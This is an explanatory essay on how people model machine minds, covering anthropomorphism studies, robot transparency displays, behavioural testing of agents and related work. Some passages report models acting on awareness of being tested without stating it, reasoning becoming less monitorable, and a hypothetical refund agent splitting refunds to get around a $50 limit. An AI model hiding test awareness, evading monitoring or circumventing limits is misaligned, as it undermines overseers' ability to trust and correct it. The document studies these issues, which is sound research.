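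When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" without human features, only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Using the AI for everything gives 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy, so the mistake has a small effect on the score, but it persisted through 60 rounds of feedback.

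The assumption can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. If you ask which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, and so is one about baby food. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, like the baby food answer, were less likely to want a link to the chatbot (39%, compared with 49%), even though other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Such an answer would be good reason to doubt a person's competence, but it is much weaker evidence against Dewey, which is usually accurate. The strange mistake may even be safer, because nobody will confuse advice on baby food with advice on car seats.

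*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. According to earlier work summarised in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people tend to treat a language model's ability to do something as all or nothing, and they underrate a model if they see its weaknesses first.

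Designers can encourage these mistakes. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) distinguishes people's tendency to see human qualities in machines from the human-like behaviour companies deliberately build into them. Such behaviour can make a system more pleasant to use and help people keep to good habits. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests that even a short video presenting language models as companions can change which mental capacities people attribute to them. Van der Meulen and colleagues advise developers not to fake human likeness if the system cannot meet the expectations this creates.

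### Is a wrong theory good enough if it predicts?

Wortham and colleagues write that the accuracy of a theory of mind is "unimportant, provided that it is predictive in terms of behaviour". This claim is close to Dennett's view, and it often holds in everyday life. A chess player can usefully assume that the computer wants to win, whatever is happening inside it. The owner of the vacuum cleaner doesn't need to know about infrared light to keep black rugs out of the dining room.

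People can use a theory about a machine to predict its behaviour well in most situations, yet be wrong in the few that matter. Suppose a hospital delivery robot stops whenever a laser at ankle height detects something in front of it. A nurse sees it stop for her every day and concludes that it watches where it is going. Her theory is wrong, but it lets her predict correctly what the robot will do when anyone walks past. If somebody leaves out a trolley with a metal tray sticking out at waist height, she would expect the robot to go around it, as a person would. But the laser passes under the tray, and the robot drives into it.

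If one encounter in 500 involves something like the tray, the nurse's theory is right 99.8% of the time. After 200 encounters, there is a 67% chance that she has never seen it fail. Her experience gives her good reason to trust the theory, and it will keep working until the robot meets something that a person would notice but its laser cannot detect. Wrong theories of machines tend to fail in unusual situations, where differences between the machine's senses or goals and a person's are more likely to affect what it does. In familiar situations, the designers have usually made sure that the machine does what people would expect.

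*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives some evidence of how much the situation affects people's ability to predict a model. 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and were right 61.4% of the time overall. They were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only adjusted an amount or degree, but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original question. The answers were yes or no, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The figures are rough with so few people, but a score well below 50% suggests that their idea of the model misled them.

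A theory that only predicts is also of limited use for repairs and safety testing. The nurse could learn from experience that the robot hits trays and warn her colleagues, but an engineer can't fix the problem without knowing that the laser is too low. Testers who choose cases by imagining what would confuse a person will try fog and darkness but may never think of trying a tray.

An inaccurate theory of mind is good enough if the situations are familiar, the machine stays the same and a wrong prediction does little harm. A household robot may meet all these conditions for years, but an AI agent won't meet any of them for long if it receives a new model every few months and can spend its owner's money.

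### Do practice and expertise help?

In an experiment, He and colleagues found no evidence that people stop making these mistakes as they gain experience with AI. People with more experience were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, and did not project their own preferences noticeably less. But using a chatbot to write emails is poor practice for predicting how it would bet, and participants did not learn whether their predictions were right until the experiment was over. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants immediate feedback, but after 60 rounds 45% of those who saw the human-like AI still did not choose the best policy.

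The model's own explanations may not help much either. When the 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers also saw its explanations, their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is worrying because people who are more confident in a prediction have less reason to check it.

Experts know more about how the machines work, but they cannot always predict what the machines will do. Waymo's engineers knew their cars' software but did not expect the cars to honk at each other all night. *Position* argues that the pressure to anthropomorphise affects AI experts as well as everyone else. Experts in other fields can also misjudge what AI can do in their own work. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which management consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

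There is little direct evidence on how well AI researchers predict the behaviour of current agents. The experiments on ordinary users mostly used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and they cover single answers, while an agent may take hundreds of actions. Predicting an agent's behaviour is probably harder, because a mistake about an early step can make the predictions for all later steps wrong.

Some kinds of practice do seem to work. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* cites research in which people better understood what knowledge an AI system used, and how it used it, after researchers made them think deliberately instead of relying on first impressions. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that step-by-step training improves people's reasoning about other people's minds. They recommend that users build a "theory of AI mind" for the system they work with, and that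 developers explain how it senses the world and how it gets from beliefs to actions.

This is good advice, but what people learn about one system may not apply to the next. A pilot can practise rare emergencies in a simulator for years on the same type of aircraft, but a nurse is unlikely to see the robot encounter an overhanging tray unless somebody arranges it. By then, a software update may have changed what the robot does.

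## Does showing a machine's decisions as it makes them improve understanding?

The nurse who thought the delivery robot watched where it was going might have realised her mistake within a minute if the robot had carried a screen showing what its laser detected. With such a display, people don't have to infer a machine's decisions from its movements. Researchers at the University of Bath built one for a small robot and tested whether it helped people who had never seen the robot.

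### A robot with six drives

The robot, R5, is cheap, runs on caterpillar tracks and searches for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. It has infrared sensors at its corners and a moving head with an ultrasonic range finder and a body-heat sensor. It does not use a camera.

R5 has six drives, which are goals with priorities. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list them from the highest priority to the lowest:

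| Drive | When it can take control | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Its priority has risen far enough and an obstacle is close | Shuts down for a fixed time to save the battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans for obstacles |
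| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some distance since it last confirmed a person, something is ahead, and the sensor picks up heat | Moves and flashes coloured lights so that the person will move too |
| Emergency Avoid | A corner sensor detects a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is not asleep | Drives around and steers away from obstacles |

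The priority of Sleep starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. R5 sleeps only next to an obstacle because somebody might trip over the robot in the middle of the floor.

A program called Instinct chooses between the drives several times a second. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019), in *Instinct*, describe how it works:

1. Instinct checks the conditions for the drives and gives control to the one with the highest priority whose conditions hold. Only one drive can be active at a time.
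2. It follows that drive's part of the plan down to a single action, such as turning by a set angle. On the way, it may have to choose between several steps, which have priorities and conditions of their own, or work through a fixed sequence.
3. The action returns "success", "failure" or "in progress". A turn takes longer than one cycle, so it returns "in progress" until the robot has finished turning.
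4. Instinct stores its place in the plan. In the next cycle it continues from there, unless the conditions no longer hold or a drive with a higher priority takes over.

Suppose R5 is roaming and approaches a person sitting by the wall. The sensor picks up heat, and Detect Human takes over from Roam. The robot flashes its lights, the person leans forward to look, and the movement sets off the heat sensor again, which R5 registers as confirmation. If one of its tracks jams at that moment, Protect Motors interrupts. This way of detecting humans is crude and would also identify a dog as a human.

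As Instinct runs, it reports each part of the plan it uses, including the sensor checks and whether each step succeeded, failed or is still in progress. R5 sends these reports over Wi-Fi to a computer, where a program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree. According to Theodorou and colleagues, each element flashes when the planner calls it, glows more brightly the more often it is called, and then slowly dims, so an observer can see what happened a moment ago. Developers can expand the tree to show single actions or collapse it to show only the drives.

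The elements that light up in the display are the ones that control the robot, so nobody has to write a separate explanation that might differ from what the program does.

### Two experiments with newcomers

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the drives lighting up in ABOD3, without any explanation of the display. The other 22 saw the video without the display. The researchers had matched the groups as closely as they could, especially for gender and the number of programmers.

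The participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, giving 0 points if it was wrong or missing, 1 if it was partly right and 2 if it was right, for a maximum total of 6.

The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol. Fifty-five adult visitors watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor stood in front of the pen, and the researchers turned the display on for some periods and off for others.

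| | Video, robot only | Video with display | In person, robot only | In person with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence rating, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gains in accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance. A t test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within the groups, gives p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the real robot. The size of the gain is less certain, since the reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.6 points for the video and 0.7 to 2.6 for the real robot. Scores varied more among people who saw the display (a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 for those who didn't), so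 the display probably helped some people a lot and others hardly at all.

The scoring was coarse, and with only one rater we can't tell how far a second would have agreed. The researchers dropped a fourth question, about why the robot sometimes stops, from the first experiment because people understood it in different ways. They say they reworded and counted it in the second, which would make the maximum score 8, but they still report scores out of 6.

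People could also read some of the answers off the screen, which is a bigger problem. One label was "Detect Human", and one question was about the robot's task. Someone who copied the label learned something true about R5 but may not be able to predict what it will do. A harder test would be to ask people, for example, whether R5 would flash its lights at a dog. Someone who had read the label might well say no.

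The researchers had expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. But in the video experiment, 15 of the 23 people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who did not see it (p = 0.050). The researchers suggest that people assume it is easy to get around a room and are surprised by how many steps the robot needs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The difference was much smaller with the real robot (p = 0.50), and the intelligence ratings hardly differed in either experiment.

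### Wrong stories that survived the display

Some people with degrees in science or engineering misunderstood the robot even though they had seen the display. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), the first report on the video experiment, quotes several of them. One thought R5 was making a 3D map of the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture.

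The pen contained a bucket and a picture, but none of R5's drives concerns either. The researchers conclude that people who lack an accurate model of a robot build a story from its surroundings and what they already know about robots. The display could have ruled out the bucket story, but only for viewers who worked out that the six drives on the screen were all R5 had.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, suggests a fuller list of what a robot should convey to people, including its purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses information, and what it knows about its environment. His example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. Hovering is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it should be flying back to base. R5's display mainly covered the current task, so a sentence about its purpose might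 have prevented some of the wrong stories. Lyons also warns against relying too much on studies in which novices see a robot briefly, because training could change how they understand it. His warning applies to both Bath experiments.

Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports further experiments, some of them online with a larger international sample. None achieved an accuracy above 59%, the same as a score of 3.52 out of 6. In the Bristol experiment, 89% of the people with the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do. That question was narrower than the accuracy score, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but some of these people were probably overconfident.

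### A talking robot and a bee costume

A screen is impractical if people have to look at something else, or if the robot is in another room. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot say aloud which behaviours it was selecting, and found that this improved people's understanding about as much as the display had. Theodorou and colleagues doubted that sound alone could replace a screen, since a planner may call thousands of plan elements a minute, but a robot can leave most of them out of what it says.

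According to Wortham's thesis, speech also made people who watched R5 on video much more confident that they understood it. He suggests that talking robots may deceive us more easily than silent ones. GPT-4's explanations of its own answers had a similar effect on people's confidence but barely improved their predictions. R5's speech did improve people's understanding, so some of their extra confidence was justified.

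Researchers outside Bath have tried similar methods. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi asked 85 people to judge a robot that folded and moved clothes and sometimes made mistakes. Short explanations in real time got the highest transparency score, followed by detailed ones when the robot changed its plan. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) built a home system in which the humanoid robot Pepper stays with the user and reports what a second robot does while fetching something out of sight.

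In another experiment in his thesis, Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on the robot. People rated the covered robot as more intelligent and likeable than the bare one, although the two behaved almost identically. They also understood the covered robot somewhat better, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the robot's explanations, which made the explanations less helpful. A company that gives its robot a friendly cover may therefore have to retest the robot's displays.

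### The plan on a phone

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019), Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues moved the display to a phone. When a user points the phone's camera at R5, the app draws the drives next to the robot and lights them up as the planner uses them. They tested the app with 45 people, who watched R5 for at least three minutes with or without it. Some participants did not answer the last two questions.

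| | Without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Dead (1) to alive (5) | 2.39 | 3.27 |
| Stagnant (1) to lively (5) | 3.30 | 4.14 |
| Unfriendly (1) to friendly (5) | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Unintelligent (1) to intelligent (5) | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 11 of 21 | 10 of 20 |
| Would trust a robot like this at home | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the researchers compared 11 such ratings. If the app had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant difference. The result for trust is also weaker under Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than the paper's test and gives p of about 0.08 instead of 0.038.

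Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that app users trusted the robot more because they could see that it had no equipment for recording sound or pictures. However, one app user they quote said the robot was "occasionally taking pictures". They also say the app improved understanding, but they quoted only a selection of people's descriptions and did not score them for accuracy. Several people without the app called the robot "he", but no app users did. The researchers see this as a sign that the app made people anthropomorphise the robot less, although app users also rated it as more alive.

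More trust is useful only if the robot deserves it. The study could not show whether R5 did, because nobody had to rely on it for anything.

### Do displays help the people who build robots?

Designers already know what the robot is for, but need help finding out why it did the wrong thing. Wortham and colleagues point out that as a robot's reasoning becomes more complex, even its designers find it hard to debug it by watching its behaviour alone.

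Suppose R5 keeps jerking back and forth in a corner because its Emergency Avoid drive backs it away from the wall and its Roam drive sends it forward again. The movement looks like a motor fault, but the display shows the two drives lighting up in turn, so the developer can start by checking the conditions for those drives. Rotsidis and colleagues mention this type of problem, in which parts of a program keep triggering and cancelling each other, as one that ABOD3 helps to find.

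A log file contains the same information, so the display's main benefit is speed. With the older editor, developers had to save a plan, load it into the planner, test it (usually with log files), and go back to the editor to correct it. ABOD3's designers wanted to combine these steps in one program.

Nobody at Bath seems to have measured how much debugging time ABOD3 saves. Theodorou and colleagues say that it proved useful for debugging, but they don't compare it with other methods, and they call for further work to test their beliefs. The 2017 paper on the two experiments expresses only "high hopes". A trial would not be hard to run. The researchers could plant the same faults in a robot's plan for two groups of developers, give one group the display and the other the log files, and time the repairs. If the effect were as large as the one on newcomers' accuracy, about 25 developers in each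 group would probably be enough to detect it.

Such a display would still have limits, because some failures do not come from the robot's decisions. A display on the vacuum cleaner would show "avoid edge" lighting up at the black rug. This would rule out the theory that the robot dislikes the dining room, but an engineer would still have to discover that black wool reflects little infrared light. The robot on the 5 by 5 grid would display only "free, so move" and "blocked, so turn right". An observer could watch both, live and with perfect accuracy, while the robot circled the top two rows until its battery ran out. The display would not show that the robot will never reach the charger, because that also depends on where the box is.

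### Systems without a readable plan

R5's small computer can store a plan of up to 255 elements, and a person named the plan's drives. A neural network has no such plan. Its behaviour depends on unlabelled numbers set by training, and a large language model has billions of them. ABOD3 could in principle light up each artificial neuron as it became active. The display would be accurate, but hardly anyone could learn anything from it. Beer's circle-catching agent had only 14 neurons, and he still needed experiments to find out how it worked.

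Parts of the Bath approach still apply. In the hybrid designs that Sifakis and Harel recommend, engineers build the decision-making from explicit models, so a car could show that it is giving way to a cyclist, though not how its camera software recognised the cyclist. The harness of a language-model agent can likewise show every command, file and message as the agent works. A user can then see that the agent has opened the wrong customer's account, but not why the model chose it.

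Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents. Researchers might look for a pattern that is present when the model reads about fraud and absent when it reads about gardening. A monitor can then display that pattern under a readable name while the model runs. Unlike "Roam" on R5's display, which refers to a part of the program that its designers wrote and named, the name "fraud" is the researchers' hypothesis about what the pattern represents. The pattern may also respond to something that tends to accompany fraud, such as large sums of money. Researchers can test the hypothesis by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

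A live view of a machine's decisions can be incomplete. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's internal method missed most of the Claude Mythos Preview responses that contained an explicit statement that the model might be in a test.

The other source of information is the reasoning that many language models write before they answer or act. Anyone can read it, and it sometimes includes things the answer leaves out. For example, one piece of reasoning showed that GPT-5.2 had recalled a required parameter from a program's release notes.

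However, a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affect its answer. Montoya and colleagues found models that acted on an awareness of being tested without mentioning it. Written reasoning can also be more useful in one model than in the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning it gives people and monitoring programs less help in detecting what the model is doing. A company that relies on reading its agent's reasoning therefore has to check after each update whether the reasoning is still useful for this.

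### Robots that are easy to read as minds

Designers can also make a machine seem understandable without showing how it works. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that two ways of earning people's trust in a robot conflict. Designers can give the robot features that encourage people to attribute beliefs and intentions to it, such as a human-like face or friendly conversation, or they can reveal how it makes decisions.

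Páez's clearest example is AI rationalization, in which a program explains a machine's action as if a person had performed it. Its developers want explanations that the machine can produce quickly and that satisfy non-experts, but they don't claim that these describe the real decision process. Páez worries that such features can further hide the real reasons. The explanations also don't help a developer repair a robot, because they describe what a person might have been thinking in its place.

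Páez argues that where much is at stake, as in medicine, finance or law, the reasons a machine gives have to match how it reached its decision. He doesn't think it is enough that people also often give reasons that may not match how they decided, and that we normally believe them unless we have cause for doubt. A lonely person who wants company from a robot may not need to know how it chooses its words, although the care home that bought it should know. Páez proposes that designers weigh the usefulness of a robot's human-like features against the risk to its users, and admits that no formula can do this for them.

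The first part of his argument is more tentative, because he thinks there is little good evidence that people really attribute minds to robots. Many studies ask participants directly, and the questions may prompt their answers. Brain-scan studies have produced conflicting results. One found that more human-like machines caused more activity in regions linked to thinking about other people's intentions, while another found no such activity, however human the machine looked.

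Páez considers live displays like ABOD3 promising, partly because he expects that people who can see a robot's software structure will find it hard to think of it as having a human-like mind. The Bath results don't support that expectation. People who saw the display on video were more likely to say the robot was thinking, and those with the phone app rated it as more alive. But in the two 2017 experiments they also described the robot more accurately. People can apparently learn how a machine works and still talk about it as if it had a mind, just as a chess programmer may say the program wants to win.

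Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published principles for robotics in 2011. The fourth says that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Theodorou and colleagues object that a manufacturer could claim to meet this principle with a manual on its website, which many users would never find or understand. They want users to be able to ask the robot itself for an accurate account of its abilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, and any unexpected events.

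A robot can give such an account in ordinary language, so Páez's two goals need not conflict, and he does not claim they must. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has just hit the metal tray. The nurse would find "Sorry, I didn't see that" natural, but she would assume that the robot usually does see trays. "My laser only detects things near the floor" is also ordinary language, and it would lead her to move the trolley.

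## Can machine behaviour be studied as a natural phenomenon?

Some researchers want to study machines much as biologists study animals, by testing and observing their behaviour. Biologists do this because animals have no program to read, but the method can also be used on machines whose makers have all the code. For example, a nurse who doubts the delivery robot's explanation of its laser can hold a tray in front of the robot at ankle, knee and waist height and note when it stops. She will learn what the robot misses without seeing its software.

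### Four questions about one agent

According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the idea began when Rahwan asked why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. He and 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, economics and evolutionary biology then called for a new science of machine behaviour. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) bases the field's main questions on four that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animals in 1963.

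A male songbird's singing in spring can be explained in four ways, all of which can be true at once. The bird's hormones and brain produce the song (mechanism), and it learned the song from older birds (development). Singing attracts mates (function), and it evolved from the simpler calls of the bird's ancestors (evolution). Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, calls the explanations by mechanism and development proximate and the other two evolutionary.

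*Concept 1*, a web page from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Rahwan works, restates the questions for machines. Function becomes the consequences that make a machine more or less common in some environment, and evolution includes the human decisions that shaped earlier versions. We can apply these questions to the refund agent whose notes led it to split large refunds to get around the $50 limit, and ask why it splits them.

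| Question | A possible answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | It reads its note about splitting before each refund | Delete the note from a copy and ask the copy for a $120 refund |
| Development | The payment system rejected a large refund in its second week | Start fresh copies and reject the first large refund for half of them |
| Function | Customers get their money quickly and give good ratings, so the company copies the agent to other shops | Compare how often companies keep agents that split refunds and agents that don't |
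| Evolution | Engineers added the notes file because an older agent kept repeating its mistakes | Give the older versions the same refunds |

Each answer suggests a different repair. Deleting the note stops this agent from splitting refunds, but new copies will learn to do it again until somebody changes the payment system. The questions also separate why the company keeps the agent from what happens inside it, which people easily confuse. "It splits refunds to please customers" may explain why the company keeps the agent, even if nothing inside the agent represents a pleased customer.

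Some of these checks are much easier on machines than on animals. In an afternoon, a developer can run a thousand identical copies of an agent and change one event for half of them, which nobody can do with songbirds. Family trees are less informative for machines, though, because a company can copy a feature from a competitor's unrelated product.

In *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, Lanovaz (2022) makes a related proposal from behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that studies how an action's consequences affect whether it happens again. He argues that engineering alone cannot explain and control what machines do. The refund agent fits his approach well because splitting a refund worked and the agent then did it more often. Neither proposal supplies the answers, though, so the ones in the table are guesses until somebody runs the checks.

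### Equal scores from different processes

Most tests of agents record only whether the agent succeeded. Manuel Cherep, Nikhil Singh and Pattie Maes argue in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) that a record of success doesn't show how the agent achieved it. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening to the seller and the other by making threats. A client who sees only the price can't tell the two negotiators apart, and may be unpleasantly surprised by how the chosen one behaves in the next negotiation.

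They put this more exactly. Let π be an agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it acts, let M(π) be its score, and let φ(π) be a property we care about, such as honesty. The score does not identify the property if two agents A and B exist with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

A behavioural test is a further measurement of what the agents do, B(π), that differs whenever the property being tested differs. In one example, two customer-service agents both get a "satisfied" rating, but one asks questions until it finds a solution and the other immediately gives a refund. If the tester makes the complaints harder, the first agent's conversations should get longer, while the second's should stay the same length.

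No tester can be sure that a real test meets this definition. A third agent might ask a growing number of pointless questions as complaints get harder, then give the refund anyway. In practice, a behavioural test distinguishes between the explanations the tester has thought of.

The invented cases show that equal scores could come from different processes. Cherep, Singh and Maes cite robot control as evidence that this happens. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained controllers for simulated bodies, such as a walker and a four-legged runner. An ordinary controller can set each motor to any force between full reverse and full forward. The team limited some controllers to those two extremes, and these generally scored about as well as the ordinary ones.

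Control theory explains why. Under fairly common conditions, the best command a at any moment is the one that makes k × a as large as possible, where a lies between −1 and 1 and k measures how much a forward push would help. The best choice is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative, so a gentle push is never better. But if the score also subtracts a² for effort, the best command is a = k/2 (within the limits), which is often gentle. As expected, the restricted controllers did worse on tasks that penalised effort. For example, they could swing a pole upright but lost points while balancing it because they could not make small corrections.

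The ordinary controllers also often drifted towards the extremes, and on most tasks this could not be seen from the score. On a real robot, constant switching between full forward and full reverse wastes energy and wears out the motors.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensors. Their controller moves each joint in a fixed rhythm:

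q(t) = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the joint's target angle at time t, a is the size of the swing, b is its midpoint, and φ sets the joint's timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while a leg swings and at another while it supports the body. A search program adjusts about a dozen such numbers, and the robot then walks without sensing whether it is falling over.

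On five simulated tasks, this controller performed about as well as one trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that needs about 800 times as many adjustable numbers. It did not match SAC, the best algorithm tested, so simple rhythms equal some learned walking policies but not all. Simulated speed was a poor guide to which controller would work better on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, because its jerky commands did not suit the real motors. The rhythmic controller's speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

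In simulation, a small change to the test would have revealed another weakness. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, SAC's performance dropped quickly. When they trained SAC with that noise from the start, it learned to ignore the sensor and still did well, so the original controller had come to depend on a reading it did not need. The rhythmic controller was immune to sensor noise but performed poorly when something pushed the robot.

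Language models can also match people's scores while behaving differently. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had models play a game that earlier researchers had given to people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden in a table, and the player loses 2 points for each cell they uncover. OpenAI's o3-Mini earned about 159 points and people about 161, a difference well within chance. But the distribution of how many cells they uncovered before choosing was clearly different. When o3-Mini and people are compared by the share of games in which they uncovered no more than a given number of cells, the largest gap is 37 percentage points.

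In half the games, the player could accept a basket marked as the default. In those games, people averaged about 175 points, while four of the models each averaged 179.54. The identical averages suggest that all four models accepted the default every time. This strategy scored well because the default basket held the most prizes. A tester who saw only the scores would conclude that these models chose better than people, and might not learn otherwise until someone marked a bad basket as the default.

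### A behavioural test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether its shopping agent compares products or buys whatever the page recommends. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built software that sits between an agent and a shopping site and changes the pages before the agent sees them. Their experiment supplies most of the design:

1. Write down rival explanations that predict different choices. The agent may go by rating and price, by labels such as "best seller", or by the order in which it sees the products.
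2. Find a task on which all of them succeed. The agent gets two similar products in two browser tabs and has to put the better one in the basket. Either choice completes the task.
3. Change one thing at a time. Show the same pair with no label, with a label on the first product, and with the same label on the second. With 50 pairs and ten labels, this makes 1,500 trials.
4. Remove the other reasons for choosing. Pick pairs with equal ratings, then also rewrite the prices so that they are equal.
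5. Decide beforehand what to measure and how often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a label raises a product's share from 50% to 60%, the tester needs about 390 independent choices with the label and 390 without it. Repeated choices between the same two products count for less, because any peculiarity of those products affects all of them.
6. Give people the same pairs.
7. Use the explanation that did best to predict choices in a new situation, and run that too. An agent that follows labels should also follow one on a clearly worse product.

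Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and collected 1,500 choices from 30 people. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the agent chose a product. The figures in every column except the last come from pairs of products whose ratings and prices could differ.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Label | Label, with equal ratings and prices |
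|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product it saw. It completed the task as reliably as an agent that compared the products, so measuring its success rate would not have revealed this pattern.

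GPT-5 seems to work through a list of tie-breakers. It mostly chose the higher rating. When the ratings were equal, a lower price added 75.5 points, and when the prices were equal too, many of the choices depended on the label. Several other models showed a similar pattern. In a separate test, larger gaps in price or rating made surprisingly little difference, which also suggests simple rules instead of careful weighing.

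The researchers' description of the agents as strongly biased is too harsh for some of these results. An agent that knows little about its user should prefer the cheaper of two products with the same rating. Some of the labels also give real information, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the one with the largest effect, which named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Following a label when everything else is equal does the user no harm. Claude Sonnet 4's 37 points are more worrying, because in that case a label could outweigh a better rating or a lower price.

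The comparison with people also needs care, because the people in the study were not spending their own money and their choices barely responded to anything, even price. Someone who clicks at random would also be unaffected by labels, so low sensitivity does not necessarily show good judgment.

### How long is a prediction good for?

A shopping agent's choice is easy to count, but a robot's path through a room is continuous, so describing it takes different mathematics. The roboticist Ulrich Nehmzow treated a mobile robot's behaviour as the joint result of the robot, its task and its environment, much as in Beer's coupled equations. He wanted to replace descriptions such as "it wanders about" with measured quantities, some from chaos theory.

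The best known of these quantities is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. Suppose we start a robot twice in almost the same place, a small distance d(0) apart. While the gap stays small, it typically changes as

d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt)

If λ is negative, the gap shrinks. A robot that steers back to a fixed distance from the wall might have a λ of −0.5 per second, and a 10 cm difference between two runs would then fall to 1 cm in under five seconds. If λ is positive, the gap grows exponentially, which is the mark of chaos. At 0.2 per second, a difference of 1 cm grows to 1 m in

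t = ln(100) / 0.2 ≈ 23 seconds

Measuring the robot's starting position more precisely extends the prediction only slightly. If we locate the robot to the millimetre instead of the centimetre, we can predict its position for only 11.5 seconds longer. To predict its position to within a metre after one minute, we would have to know where it started to about 6 thousandths of a millimetre, and for two minutes the error would have to be smaller than an atom.

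The same robot can be predictable in one room and chaotic in another, depending on the furniture. Suppose a robot bounces off obstacles like a ball, and in two runs it approaches a flat wall on parallel paths 1 cm apart. The paths are still parallel and 1 cm apart after the bounce. If the robot instead hits a round pillar with a radius of 20 cm almost head-on, the two paths leave in directions that differ by about 6 degrees, and after another 3 metres they are roughly 30 cm apart.

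An engineer can estimate λ from a long record of one robot's path. The robot's next movement depends on its heading and speed as well as its position, and a few successive positions contain all three. The engineer searches the record for pairs of moments, well separated in time, at which these short sequences almost match, then measures the distance between the two paths over the following seconds. If the typical gap is 1 cm at first, 2.7 cm after five seconds and 7.4 cm after ten, its natural logarithm rises by 1 every five seconds, so λ is 0.2 per second. The growth eventually levels off because the gap cannot exceed the size of the room.

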